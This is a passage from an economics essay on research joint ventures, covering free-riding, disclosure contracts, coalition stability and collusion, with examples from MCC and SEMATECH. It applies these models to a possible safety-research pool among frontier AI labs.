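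The game represents effort as a single number, but a real member can contribute too little in several ways. It can supply too little money or too few working hours, which its partners should be able to see in the accounts. It can send the promised number of researchers but choose weak ones, which may take a year or two to become obvious. Or it can send excellent researchers who learn all they can but say little about what their own company knows, which the partners may never discover.

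### Staffing and disclosure at MCC

Ten American computer and chip companies founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) in 1982, and at first it had little trouble raising money. Each founder paid $500,000 to join and then subscribed to particular projects. According to Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete*, the members were also supposed to lend it researchers, who would return after several years with the new technology.

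Bobby Inman, the first chief executive, recalled that the companies offered people who "could be spared, not the ones that would do first-class research". He turned most of them down and hired about 90 percent of the researchers from outside. *Licensing and the Sharing of Knowledge in Research Joint Ventures* (Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington, 1991) suggests that the companies may have feared their best people would reveal more than they learned. The companies may also have needed those people for their own work.

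Hiring outsiders improved the staff but left MCC with few people who knew the members' businesses. Jerry Werner, who ran technology transfer for MCC's computer-aided design programme, told Texas Monthly that members found it hard to describe their problems in detail because competitors might hear about them. From 1985 to 1988, MCC wrote 70 percent of its computer-aided design programs in LISP, a programming language that none of its members adopted.

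In *He Built It, But They Didn't Come* (1994), Werner writes that MCC's member companies had expected research worth five or ten times what they paid, and that many felt they had not even got their money back. Much of the research sat unused in the groups that members had set up to receive it. A Honeywell executive complained that his company had spent more than $16 million in the early years and got nothing for it. Anderson reported in *Defections Plague MCC's Superconductivity Venture* that NCR and five other original members soon left that programme. By 1994, MCC's private funding had fallen to less than half its peak of more than $60 million a year.

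MCC had problems besides free-riding. Its founders' mainframe business was collapsing, and the Japanese computer project that had frightened them into cooperating achieved little. Members also ignored reports they had already paid for, which was a failure to use research rather than to contribute to it. The head of MCC's most productive division, which worked on hardware, had twenty years' experience in industry.

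Rivals do sometimes lend staff to a joint venture. In September 1989, SEMATECH, a later semiconductor consortium, had 181 employees of member companies in management and engineering posts, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Their assignments typically lasted two years.

### Contracts that make disclosure pay

Bhattacharya and colleagues designed a contract that pays firms to share what they know. In their model, each firm privately learns how much it knows and decides how much of that to reveal, though it cannot claim knowledge it lacks. The firms then work separately on the same innovation, and none can see how hard the others try. They later compete on price, so if two firms sell the innovation, neither makes a profit. The best-informed firm has nothing to learn from the others, so it won't share what it knows unless someone pays it.

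Under the contract, the firm that reveals the most becomes the leader. If another firm succeeds, it pays the leader a licence fee out of its profit, and the leader stays out of the market because competing would destroy that profit.

Suppose there are two firms, the innovation is worth 100, and a firm with the leader's knowledge must spend 75P² to succeed with probability P. After full disclosure, it is efficient for each firm to spend 12 for a 40 percent chance of success. The right licence fee is then 40, which leaves a successful follower with 60. This is the value its success adds on average, since the leader would have had the innovation anyway 40 percent of the time.

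Suppose also that the follower has almost no chance without the leader's knowledge. The leader can reveal a trivial amount, still qualify as leader, and buy a 67 percent chance of succeeding alone. The expected profits are:

| | Leader | Follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader conceals its knowledge | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| Full disclosure, licence fee only | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Full disclosure, licence fee and entry fee of 12 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

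The leader prefers to conceal what it knows if the follower pays only a licence fee, but discloses everything if the follower must also pay an entry fee for the right to do the research.

Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that the two fees together always produce full disclosure and efficient effort if the leader can also limit how many firms take part. Licence fees alone are enough if each of n firms would have at least a 1/n chance of success even with the least knowledge, but they can fail when superior knowledge is rare and valuable. *Information Sharing, Research Coordination and Membership of Research Joint Ventures* (Barba Navaretti, Bussoli and colleagues, 2002) also finds that a wider initial gap between two firms reduces the gain from sharing information, because the stronger firm would rather exploit a discovery itself.

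The contract would be hard to use because charging rivals for permission to do research looks anticompetitive, and an impartial overseer has to certify which firm revealed the most. Certifying this may be impossible if each firm knows something different, as frontier labs probably do. *Bargaining and Sharing Innovative Knowledge*, by d'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet, studies fees that vary with how much a firm discloses, but then someone has to measure the amount.

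Perez-Castrillo and Sandonis (1997), in *Disclosure of know-how in research joint ventures*, rely on penalties instead. In Atallah's summary of their model, disclosure lowers the expected cost of a joint project, but firms have trouble writing disclosure into a contract, so a venture may never form. Penalties make firms more willing to disclose know-how and to join.

Suppose disclosure costs a firm 6 in lost advantage and cuts the risk that the project goes over budget from 50 to 20 percent. A penalty of 20 for going over budget is then just enough to offset that loss, because disclosure lowers the expected penalty by 6 (30 percent of 20). But if both partners pay the penalty to each other, the payments cancel out. If they pay an outsider, each expects to lose 4 (20 percent of 20) even when both disclose, which makes the venture less attractive.

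*Coordinating Research Through Research Joint Ventures* (Gandal and Scotchmer, 1993) describes a similar difficulty that arises when a venture tries to give the most work to its ablest member. Suppose the venture needs 12 units of research, and x units cost an able lab x²/2 and a weaker lab 3x²/2. The cheapest split is 9 units for the able lab and 3 for the weaker one, at a total cost of 54, while an even split would cost 72. Without compensation, the able lab would pretend to be weak to get an even split, because 9 units cost it 40.5 and 6 units only 18. The weaker lab saves 40.5 under the uneven split, so it could pay the able lab's extra cost of 22.5.

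Gandal and Scotchmer show that a venture can achieve the research levels that maximise joint profit even if only each firm knows its own ability. Payments between members can achieve this without outside money because they can depend on later evidence of ability. If the venture cannot observe effort either, such payments may no longer work. Poor results might come from a weak lab that tried hard or an able one that did not, and the payments needed to motivate both may not add up to zero or may cause a member to leave.

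### Testing the remedies

A government or charity could offer matching funds. In the contribution game with five members, it would have to pay 80 percent of each member's costs to get efficient effort. A one-for-one match would raise effort only from 2 units to 4, when 10 is efficient. With two members, a one-for-one match would produce efficient effort, and *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* also finds that a subsidy of half the cost of cooperative research is always best. Members could get the same effect without a subsidy by splitting every bill equally, as in Katz's cost-sharing rule. But both methods reward only contributions that the partners can measure.

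A consortium can also charge members according to their sales, as SEMATECH did, but this determines only what each member pays, not what it discloses. A royalty on a partner's sales gives a firm a reason to teach that partner well, because the firm earns more when the partner sells more. In *Optimal know-how transfers in licensing contracts*, Mendi, Moner-Colonques and Sempere-Monerris find that the best licensing contract includes such a royalty, though the licensor does not always transfer everything it knows. Royalties are hard to apply to safety research, because a method for detecting deception in a model has no sales of its own. A lab could instead receive a royalty on all of a rival's sales, but it would then have less reason to compete for that rival's customers.

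Researchers in a central laboratory can see who contributes, and Atallah cites Fransman's view that firms share more in joint facilities than in separate ones. But MCC's members held back their best people and the details of their problems even though it had a central laboratory. *Research joint ventures vs. cross licensing agreements* (Pastor and Sandonis, 2002) finds that a joint venture gives firms better incentives and spreads know-how further than an agreement to license technology to each other. But partners in a joint venture may withhold know-how, which sometimes makes licensing the better choice.

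Audits work well for money and compute, but members may have too little incentive to carry them out. *The Organization of Research Corporations and Researcher Ability* (Cassiman, 1998) models a consortium whose members monitor its choice of projects and divide the benefit equally. Each member stops monitoring when its own share of the benefit no longer justifies the cost. As membership grows, the shares shrink so much that even total monitoring falls. Labs would probably face the same temptation when checking each other's contributions, so a large consortium would need an auditor paid from common funds.

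Cassiman also sees an advantage in weak monitoring, because good researchers value the freedom to choose their projects. Staff turnover at MCC was 3 percent under Inman. It rose to 20 percent under his successor, when the member companies handed their dealings with MCC to division managers, who demanded quicker results. It reached 30 percent in 1990, when the next chief executive began treating each programme as a separate profit centre. MCC's funding and prospects were also worsening, so the tighter control may explain only part of the increase.

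Firms that expect to deal with each other again can punish a member that cheats. In the contribution game with five members, suppose all have agreed to give 10 units a year and will permanently go back to 2 if they discover that someone has cheated. A member that cheats gains 32 a year until the others notice and loses 32 a year afterwards. If it values a payoff 20 percent less for each year it has to wait, it will keep the agreement as long as the others would notice cheating within three years. They may take much longer to notice that a member is withholding know-how. A lab that expects someone to win the AI race within two years also has less reason to worry about future punishment.

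Giving each member its own tasks makes it easier to see who has failed to deliver. But members need time to negotiate who does what. Atallah cites a US Department of Commerce estimate that firms need at least a year to agree on a research agenda. A lab that owns a task also controls what it tells the others about it. Rosenkranz and Schmitz (1999), in *Know-How Disclosure and Incomplete Contracts*, find that when partners have to disclose know-how, it can be best for them to own the results jointly, with each holding a veto. The veto may reassure a firm that its partner cannot learn its know-how and then go ahead without it.

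### What labs could promise each other

Judging by these models, frontier labs that pool safety research will find money and compute easiest to contribute. Partners can check a promised number of chip-hours against usage records, but they have no comparable way to check whether a lab has reported everything it learned about its unreleased AI models. Those findings might reveal a new capability to rivals or a serious flaw to customers and regulators. In Atallah's model, the risk of leaks to firms outside the venture can also stop members from sharing with each other.

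A safety consortium could therefore have a large budget and still learn little from the leading lab, whose knowledge is the rarest and most valuable. The 2025 evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic left out unreleased models, so it did not test whether labs would share that knowledge. Labs could instead promise to let partners run their own tests on unreleased models. Partners would know whether they had access, but they could still miss a problem that the lab had already found.

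## Who joins a research coalition, who stays out and who leaves

A firm can free-ride without breaking any promise by staying out of the venture and using whatever research leaks out. In other cases, a firm wants to join but the members won't let it in. Either problem can leave a venture with too few members.

Economists call a coalition internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Any firm that accepts the rules can join under open membership, but under closed membership the members can refuse, so a coalition may last even though outsiders want to join. Atallah therefore counts a venture as stable if no member wants to leave, the members don't want to expel anyone, and either no outsider wants to join or the members would lose by admitting one.

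### Why four firms may shut out a fifth

Bloch (1995), in *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies*, models firms that form groups to lower their production costs and then compete. In the model, the groups that form are unequal in size and inefficient. Yi (1998), in *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains*, restates the model in a form that is easy to work with. A firm's unit cost falls by 1 for every firm in its group, counting itself, so a lone firm saves 1 and each member of a group of four saves 4.

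Suppose there are five firms in a Cournot market where each extra unit of output lowers the price by one. Let m be the price at which nobody buys, minus a firm's unit cost before any saving. Each firm's output is then

[m + 6 × (its own saving) − (the savings of all five firms added together)] / 6

If k firms form one group and the rest form another, the savings add up to k² + (5 − k)². Each member of the first group therefore produces

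[m + 6k − k² − (5 − k)²] / 6

The part after m is 5 when k is 3, rises to 7 when k is 4, and returns to 5 when all five firms are together. The table uses m = 20.

| Firms in the larger group | Profit per member | Profit per firm outside | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.4 | 10.0 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 20.3 | 2.3 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 17.4 | – | 20.8 |

Four firms earn most if they leave the fifth out, because admitting it would lower their costs a little but turn a weak competitor into an equal one. Each member's saving would rise from 4 to 5, which by itself would add one unit to its output. But the newcomer's saving would rise from 1 to 5. Together with the members' gains, that would raise the five firms' total saving by 8, which would reduce each member's output by 1.33 units. With n firms, the larger group has about (3n + 1)/4 members, or 16 out of 21.

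The fifth firm would be much better off inside, so it would join if membership were open, and no firm would then want to leave. Yi proves that when firms are identical, the industry-wide venture is the only stable outcome under open membership and is best for customers and total welfare. In the example, excluding the fifth firm lowers welfare by 10 percent.

An entry fee can sometimes solve the problem. The fifth firm gains 15.1 by joining and the four members lose 11.6 between them, so it could afford to compensate them. But if m is 100 and nine of ten firms have already formed a venture, the tenth would gain 93 by joining while the nine would lose 118. The tenth firm's gain is too small to cover that loss, because the wider cost savings push the price down and customers get much of the benefit.

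Dean Witter, which issued the Discover card, alleged in court that the Visa joint venture had harmed it by refusing to admit it as a member. Visa replied that its rules protected investments it had already made. Three rival research ventures in American high-definition television merged in 1993 after the Federal Communications Commission strongly urged them to.

Visa's argument shows a gap in the model, which takes the cost savings as given and doesn't account for who did the research. If latecomers can join freely, early members have less reason to invest. Yi notes that antitrust scholars accept this objection and favour fees that make latecomers pay towards the earlier work.

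The four firms also have less reason to exclude the fifth when the firms' products differ. By Bloch's formula, they would admit it if θ, the similarity of the products, were below 0.5. They would also be more willing to admit it if each new member added more to the savings than the one before, which might happen if the partners' skills complement each other. If each new member adds less than the one before, the industry can split into more groups. In one of Yi's examples, an industry of 8 to 36 firms splits into three groups, one of them a single firm.

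### When outsiders prefer to stay out

In Bloch's model, outsiders get nothing from the venture. At the other extreme, everyone benefits from the research, whether or not they helped pay for it. The earlier contribution game with five firms illustrates this case if we assume that outsiders benefit too and members keep their promises. Each unit of effort is worth 2 to every firm, and e units cost the firm that does them e²/2. A firm on its own still does 2 units. Members of a coalition count each other's gains, so in a coalition of k firms each does 2k units.

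| Coalition members | Total effort | Payoff per member | Payoff per outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 18 |
| 2 | 14 | 20 | 26 |
| 3 | 22 | 26 | 42 |
| 4 | 34 | 36 | 66 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | – |

Here the members would welcome anyone, since their payoff rises with every firm that joins. But a firm in the full coalition would raise its payoff from 50 to 66 by leaving, and a member of a coalition of four would also gain by leaving. A coalition of three is stable, because a member that left would still get 26 and an outsider that joined would drop from 42 to 36. Total effort is then 22 units, more than double what the firms would do separately but less than half of what they could do together.

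International environmental agreements have the same difficulty, and Carraro and Siniscalco (1997) find that agreements among only some of the countries tend to prevail. The remedies they review include threats and linking one agreement to another. A threat by the other four firms to stop cooperating if the fifth left would be hard to believe. Carrying it out would cut the fifth firm's payoff to 18, but it would also cut the payoff of each of the four from 36 to 18.

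Linking agreements looks more promising. *Designing Research Coalition in Promoting GEOSS* (Heumesser, 2008), a paper on an international system for sharing environmental data, describes pairing research whose results are open to everyone with a second agreement that benefits only members. In the example, a members-only benefit worth more than 16 would keep the fifth firm in the coalition.

Whether open membership is better also depends on spillovers. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* (Yi, 1998) finds that when spillovers are high, closed membership leads to more concentrated coalitions and more research than open membership does, though the industry-wide coalition is rare under either rule. One likely reason closed membership leads to more research is that a firm can't always leave a large group for a smaller one that does less, because the smaller group may refuse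 it.

Most real cases fall between these extremes, with only some results leaking. Poyago-Theotoky (1995), in *Equilibrium and Optimal Size of a Research Joint Venture in an Oligopoly*, found that the venture that forms is usually smaller than the best size, which includes every firm. Atallah points out that she judged the best size by the industry's profits, so the firms would earn more in total if they all joined.

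In Atallah's simulations of ten firms, members of the venture share everything with each other, but part of what they share leaks to outsiders. Members block newcomers if little leaks, while outsiders don't want to join if a lot does. The switch comes roughly where outsiders learn as much from the sharing as members do. With five members and a leak of 80 percent, for example, each member learns from four partners, and an outsider gets 80 percent of five firms' findings, which is equivalent to learning from four firms. The venture is smallest when spillovers are very high, although society would then gain most from a large one.

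### Leaving and cheating

Running a large venture also takes money and time. In *Coordination Costs*, Falvey, Poyago-Theotoky and Teerasuwannajak (2006) assume that each unit of research costs more as membership grows. The venture that forms is then even smaller and falls further short of the best size. They cite interviews with participants in 18 government-funded research ventures related to car manufacturing. One participant complained of having to schedule meetings a year in advance and vowed never to join such a large venture again.

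Members do leave, as several did at MCC and later at SEMATECH. Falvey and colleagues also cite Bruce Kogut's finding that 54 percent of a sample of American joint ventures ended within seven years. Kogut attributed many of these endings to business failure, so the figure doesn't show how often partners fell out.

A firm can also stay in the venture and secretly break the agreement. Kesteloot and Veugelers (1995) studied whether cooperation is stable between two firms that deal with each other repeatedly. How a firm cheats depends on what the firms agreed to do. In the earlier worked example of a research cartel, when β is 0.8, each firm promises 6.1 units of research and would do best to cheat by doing only 3.9. When β is 0.2, each promises to do only 3.6 units and would cheat by doing 5.8, to take customers from its partner. In both cases a firm gains about as much from one year of cheating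 as it would lose in each later year if the agreement collapsed, so patient firms can keep to it. If labs had agreed to trim their safety budgets, a lab would cheat by doing more safety research than it had promised.

### Unequal firms

Röller and colleagues model why a large firm might avoid a smaller research partner. Two firms start with different costs. If they do research separately, the larger, lower-cost firm does more of it because it sells more, and its cost advantage grows. A joint venture lowers both firms' costs by the same amount, so the advantage stops growing and the larger firm earns less in the product market than it would if it stayed out. The smaller firm can offer to pay more of the research bill, but if the initial cost gap is wide enough, it can't afford to cover the larger firm's loss.

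Röller and colleagues tested this on ventures that American firms had registered under the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which limits the antitrust damages that registered ventures face. The sample covers 174 ventures from 1988 to 1994 and 445 firms. They matched the firms into 20,942 pairs, of which 502 were in a venture together, and measured size by assets. Firms of similar size were more likely to be partners. The estimated effect of a size difference was −0.114, which was statistically significant (t-statistic of −3.54).

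I consider this moderate support for the theory. Many of the pairs share a firm, so they aren't independent observations, and the result is probably less certain than the t-statistic suggests. The measure of size difference is divided by the logarithm of the venture's membership, so it may partly reflect the number of members, although the analysis also controls for membership separately. Firms of similar size may also choose each other because they have similar research needs, rather than to exclude others. Röller and colleagues think their estimate is conservative because small firms are under-represented in the data.

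The same data bear on whether cooperation reduces research effort. Among the 502 pairs, research spending as a share of revenue was on average 0.36 percentage points higher in the year the venture formed than in the year before. Members of larger ventures increased their spending more. This comparison covers a single year, and firms may form ventures when they are expanding their research anyway.

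European evidence on size is less clear. Barba Navaretti and colleagues studied ventures under the Eureka programme and found that the gains from cooperation were largest when partners differed moderately. A wider gap makes the stronger firm less willing to share, but it can increase the savings from closing a duplicate laboratory. Partners were somewhat more alike than other pairs but still differed greatly on average. Most made competing products, so direct rivalry did not prevent cooperation.

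*The R&D Productivity Puzzle* (Heydari, Kanik and Montoya-Blandón, 2026) models firms that choose their research partners one by one. Linked firms get the full benefit of each other's research but set their own budgets. Suppose two linked firms have the same other partners, and one gets twice the cost reduction from the same research spending. That firm will spend four times as much on research and contribute four times the cost reduction, yet both firms will have the same production costs and the same sales. The more productive researcher therefore earns less, because it spends more on research. If the gap in ability is wide enough, the more productive firm cuts the link, and the firms sort themselves into a strong cluster and a weak one.

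In simulations with six firms, Heydari and colleagues find that welfare is higher with the two clusters than when every firm is linked. Yi finds instead that the industry-wide venture is best, but in a model that holds each member's contribution fixed. When firms choose their own budgets, each does less research if more of its competitors get the results, so an industry-wide pool without joint budgets could be worse than two smaller ones.

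Open membership doesn't guarantee that unequal firms will join, either. In *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms*, Belleflamme (1998) changes Bloch's model so that some firms save more than others from each additional partner. Suppose there are four firms, which save 1, 3, 5 and 6 respectively for each member of their group, again counting themselves. If the first firm leaves a group of all four, its own saving falls by 3, but its rivals' savings fall by a total of 14, so it sells more. It therefore stays out, although it is free to join. If the second firm saves 2 per member instead of 3, no arrangement is stable, because some firm always wants to move.

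### Who would join a safety pool

Frontier labs sell similar products and differ in research ability. These models predict a small coalition of leading labs when members can keep safety results to themselves and those results help win customers. The coalition might be stable and profitable for its members but leave out the labs that most need its methods.

If the pool publishes its results, anyone can use them, so other labs have little reason to join and pay. They can read the findings, keep just enough safety researchers to apply them, and spend the rest of their money on capability research.

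If outside labs could harm the members, the members have a reason to want those labs to have their results. In the five-firm example, each of the four members loses 2.9 in profit when the fifth joins. If that firm's models exposed each member to an expected loss of more than 2.9, and the shared research would prevent it, the members would be better off letting the firm in, and they might even give it the results for free.

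Giving away a research pool's results would make outside labs safer without giving them a reason to contribute. The pool could publish its safety methods and reserve some other benefit for members, such as access to shared compute. Reserving warnings about newly discovered dangers would be a poor choice, because a lab that didn't receive them could cause the disaster the pool was trying to prevent.

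## Joint research as an aid to price collusion

A benefit reserved for members can hold a research coalition together, but it can also help the members keep prices high, because they can threaten to withdraw it from anyone who undercuts them. Rival firms can sometimes keep prices high without a formal agreement if each expects that cutting its price would start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. Joint research can make tacit collusion easier by giving firms more to lose, making their costs more alike, bringing their staff together regularly and linking their dealings in several markets.

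### Ending the venture as a punishment

Martin (1996), in *R & D joint ventures and tacit product market collusion*, showed how the threat of ending a joint venture supports high prices. Cabral (2000), summarising the argument in *R&D cooperation and product market competition*, explains that firms can sustain more collusion if cheating on price also ends their research agreement.

Suppose two firms collude and each earns πC per period. A firm that cheats earns πD for one period, after which both compete and earn πN. The venture is worth v per period to each firm, and it ends when the collusion does. The discount factor, δ (delta), is the value today of a dollar received next period. A cheater gains πD − πC once and then loses πC − πN + v in every later period, so collusion holds if

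δ ≥ (πD − πC) / (πD − πN + v)

In a Cournot market with linear demand where a monopolist would earn 1, two colluding firms earn 0.5 each, a firm that cheats earns 0.5625, and competing firms earn 0.444 each. Without a joint venture, the firms can collude only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.53. If the venture is worth 0.05 to each firm, a tenth of its profit from collusion, the threshold falls to 0.37.

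| Lowest discount factor that sustains collusion | v = 0 | v = 0.05 | v = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms choosing quantities | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Four firms choosing quantities | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Two firms choosing prices, identical products | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

A research joint venture does much less to sustain collusion when firms with identical products compete on price. A price war already eliminates their profits, so losing the venture adds little to the punishment for undercutting the collusive price.

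If a period is a year, most firms in a stable industry have a discount factor well above 0.53 and could collude without a venture. The venture matters when firms doubt the arrangement will last. Suppose a firm values next year's dollar at 90 cents but sees a 50 percent chance each year that a new technology will end the arrangement. Its effective discount factor is 0.45, so in the two-firm Cournot market it would collude with the venture but not without it.

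If a firm threatens to end joint research should its partner cheat on prices, carrying out the threat would also hurt the firm making it, as with a threat to dissolve a research coalition. The two firms may therefore prefer to make peace and continue the research.

### Similar costs, regular contact and several markets

Collusion is harder when one firm has much lower costs, because that firm can earn a high profit by competing. Suppose that, in the same two-firm market, an innovation lowers unit costs by 0.4. If only one firm has it, that firm earns 0.64 by competing and its rival earns 0.16. The innovator would earn only 0.5 by producing half of the monopoly output, so it would rather compete. If both firms have the innovation, each earns 0.444 by competing, so both would gain by splitting the monopoly output and earning 0.5 each.

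A firm that had already made the discovery would not share it on these terms. But before the research starts, either firm might succeed, and each can expect an average of only 0.40 from working alone. A venture that shares all results therefore suits firms that hope to collude later. Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, attribute this argument to a 2009 model by Miyagiwa.

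Partners who meet regularly can exchange prices and plans, and in a 2009 model by Cooper and Ross, firms can also use a venture to signal that they intend to cooperate. Sovinsky, in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, describes several cases of research partners accused of collusion. Samsung, Hynix, Elpida and Infineon pleaded guilty to fixing the price of memory chips and paid more than $732 million in fines, while a fifth company, Micron, escaped criminal fines by informing on the others. The companies had belonged to various research joint ventures, and Micron was a member of SEMATECH. Such cases show that research partners sometimes fix prices, but these firms might have done so without the ventures.

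Firms that meet in several markets can use one market to enforce collusion in another, as Bernheim and Whinston argued in 1990. Suppose cheating in market A would gain a firm 6 now and cost it 5 in every later year, while cheating in market B would gain it 2 and also cost it 5 a year. If the discount factor δ is 0.5, the future losses in each market are worth 5 today, so the firm would cheat in A but not in B. If cheating in either market ends collusion in both, the firm compares a total gain of 8 with a total loss of 10 and cheats in neither. Linking the markets helps only because the loss from cheating in B is larger than the gain. Linking two markets like A would double both the gain and the loss, so the firm would still cheat.

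Several research ventures can work in the same way. Chevron, Amoco, Exxon and Texaco each took part in more than 70 of the ventures that Duso and colleagues studied.

However, Sovinsky cites a 2002 model by Lambertini, Poddar and Sasaki in which developing a product jointly can make collusion less stable. Levy argued in 2012 that restricting ventures may do little to prevent tacit collusion if firms can still share technology in other ways, such as licensing.

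### Lower prices or slower research

Martin assumes that partners can enforce their promises about research spending. Cabral assumes that neither firm can see how much research the other does, so each has to find it worthwhile to keep its promise. In that setting, cooperation can lower prices.

Suppose each of two firms earns 20 a year at the monopoly price, and a discovery that both could use would raise this to 24. Research costs each firm 10 a year. The chance of a discovery is 50 percent a year if both do research and 10 percent if only one does, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. At the monopoly price, a firm that skips a year of research saves 10 and loses only 9.2 in expected future profit, so the joint research stops.

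The firms can rescue the joint research by cutting their price until each earns about 18.7. Because they now earn less while they wait for the discovery, no firm gains by skipping research. Each firm's present and future profits are worth 212 today, compared with 200 if they had kept the monopoly price and done no research. Customers pay less until the discovery, and then the monopoly price returns.

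If the firms could enforce their research promises by contract, they would have no reason to cut the price. Closer checking of contributions, which helps prevent free-riding, could therefore make customers pay more in this case. Even without contracts, the firms might not cut the price. Cabral finds that they could do just as well by charging the monopoly price throughout and threatening to abandon the project if it keeps failing.

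Cabral's other result is that colluding firms may slow research that costs them nothing. This can happen when a discovery would make price wars less damaging to them, for example by increasing demand so much that neither firm has the capacity to take the other's customers.

Suppose each firm earns 10 a year at the monopoly price. After the discovery, each would earn 12 by colluding and 11.5 in a price war. If the discovery is certain to arrive next year, a firm that undercuts its rival now gains up to 10 and later loses 0.5 a year, a loss worth 4.5 today. The firms therefore cannot hold the monopoly price, and the most each can earn this year is 4.5.

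If they slow the research so that the discovery has only a 90 percent chance of arriving each year, a firm that cheats risks getting stuck in a price war with the old technology, earning nothing. This risk is enough to sustain the monopoly price, and the value of each firm's profits rises from 112.5 to 117.8. Cabral presents both results as possible under particular conditions, and had little evidence on whether firms behave this way.

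### Market shares after firms join

Researchers rarely have good data on prices and costs across many industries, so Duso and colleagues looked at market shares instead. The following example shows why shares are informative. Four firms choose quantities in a market where the price is 10 minus total output, and each firm has a unit cost of 5. Two of them form a venture, which may help them collude, lower their unit costs to 4, or do both.

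| | Members' market share | Total output | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the venture | 50% | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Collusion only | 33% | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| Lower costs only | 73% | 4.40 | 5.60 |
| Collusion and lower costs | 50% | 4.00 | 6.00 |

Members that collude cut their output to raise the price, and the other firms expand and take some of their customers. Members with lower costs expand and gain share. A fall in members' share therefore indicates that collusion has outweighed any cost savings and that customers are worse off. A steady share does not rule out collusion, however. In the last row, customers pay the same as before the venture, but they would have paid 5.60 if the members had competed.

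Duso and colleagues applied this test to ventures that American firms registered under the National Cooperative Research Act between 1985 and 1999. They compared members with other firms in the same industries and estimated how a firm's market share changed over the year it took part and the two years after. They controlled for its earlier share and its research spending, and used its past patents and size to account for firms choosing whether to join.

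They called two firms direct competitors if both had the same main industry code. They also counted the direct competitors each firm met across all its ventures, and sorted these networks of competitors by size.

| Ventures a firm belongs to | Change in market share (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No direct competitors | +3.4 | 2.0 |
| At least one direct competitor | −0.2 | 0.6 |
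| Small network of competitors | +0.4 | 0.8 |
| Medium network | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| Large network | −2.8 | 1.4 |

On average, members of ventures with competitors neither gained nor lost significant market share. Members of large networks did lose share, and Duso and colleagues estimate that the losses become significant once a firm is linked to more than 18 percent of its direct competitors. About 29 percent of their observations of firms in ventures with competitors were above that level, as were 16 of the 34 firms in electronic computers in 1991. The published version, *Collusion through joint R&D* (2014), also reports robust evidence about large networks of direct competitors.

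The estimated gain for ventures without competitors is 3.4 with a standard error of 2.0, which would normally be significant only at the 10 percent level, although the text of the 2010 version describes it as significant at the 5 percent level. The loss in large networks is significant at the 5 percent level.

Large networks might also lose share because they are badly run. To check this, Duso and colleagues looked at large networks of firms that do not compete and found that their members gained share. The comparison is helpful but not decisive, because competitors have more reason to hide what they know from each other, so free-riding may be worse among them. The test also depends on outsiders who can take customers from the members, so it would not work for a venture that included the whole industry.

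### What happened when informing became more attractive

Sovinsky (2022) studies why firms join ventures rather than what happens afterwards. (Earlier versions, by Goeree and Helland and later by Sovinsky and Helland, are not separate evidence.) In 1993 the US Justice Department made it much easier for a cartel member to escape prosecution by informing on the others. Leniency became automatic for the first company to come forward if no investigation had begun, and it protected that company's employees. In 1994 the department extended leniency to individuals who came forward on their own.

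These changes made collusion riskier without making joint research less useful. If firms then became less likely to join research ventures, some had presumably been joining partly to collude.

Using ventures formed between 1986 and 2001, Sovinsky estimated how the change affected a firm's probability of joining a given venture in a given year. The probability fell by an average of 41 percent among computer and semiconductor manufacturers, 34 percent among telecommunications firms and 33 percent in petroleum refining. These probabilities were already small. In the broadest computer market, for example, the 28 percent fall was only 0.3 percentage points, from 1.1 percent. The estimates also varied with the definition of the market, from 21 to 90 percent in computers alone.

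The leniency change applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Sovinsky mentions two other changes in the same period that could have affected research partnerships, the internet stock boom that began around 1995 and the reorganisation of the telephone industry.

Several checks support the collusion explanation. The leniency change had no significant effect on firms' research spending or patents. Congress extended legal protection to joint production in 1993, which should have encouraged more ventures. In the computer industry, the fall was larger for ventures whose members controlled more of the market, as one would expect if firms had valued them for collusion. Long-distance telephone companies did not fit this pattern, since they remained more likely to join the ventures with the most market power.

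Firms with no wish to collude may also have started avoiding their rivals because the legal risk had grown. Before 1995 the largest criminal fine for an antitrust offence was $6 million, and after 1996 the average fine was higher than that. The study still gives good reason to suspect that the chance to collude was part of what attracted firms to some ventures, but it can't show that any venture raised prices.

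A laboratory experiment avoids some of these problems because the researcher decides who can cooperate. Suetens (2008) ran one and found that cooperation on research made price collusion easier. The experiment supports the causal link, but it cannot show how often real firms use joint research to collude on prices.

### Efficiency gains in semiconductors

In *Market Power versus Efficiency Effects of Mergers and Research Joint Ventures*, Gugler and Siebert (2007) compared mergers with research joint ventures in the semiconductor industry, accounting for firms' choice of whether to enter them. Efficiency gains outweighed market power effects in both. Duso and colleagues report that the ventures in this study raised members' market share by a total of 0.52 percentage points.

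This is evidence that research ventures between chip makers benefited customers on balance. But it is an average over all the ventures, and the average can be positive even if some of them mainly helped their members collude. Customers can also be better off overall even if collusion took away part of the benefit of lower costs.

Sovinsky's results for the same industry are therefore compatible with Gugler and Siebert's. The probability of joining a venture fell by 57 to 90 percent among makers of memory chips and microprocessors, the largest falls in the computer markets. A chip maker could have joined a venture that lowered its costs and also valued the chance to discuss prices. Networks in the industry were also fairly small relative to its size. In 1997 Texas Instruments shared research ventures with 22 of its 127 competitors, or 17 percent, just below the level at which Duso and colleagues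 find significant losses of market share.

### How this applies to a safety pool

The 18 percent threshold is not much use for frontier labs because it comes from data in which the typical industry had 34 firms. In an industry of five labs, a lab that works with one of the others is already linked to 25 percent of its competitors.

The models are more helpful because they show which features of a pool could support collusion. If members share compute, they could threaten to withdraw it from a lab that cuts its prices, whereas published safety findings can't be withdrawn. The more valuable the compute is, the stronger the threat. Members could use the same threat to support an agreement to hold back on quality or safety. A pool could weaken the threat by basing access to the compute only on research contributions and appointing an outside administrator who has no interest in the members' prices.

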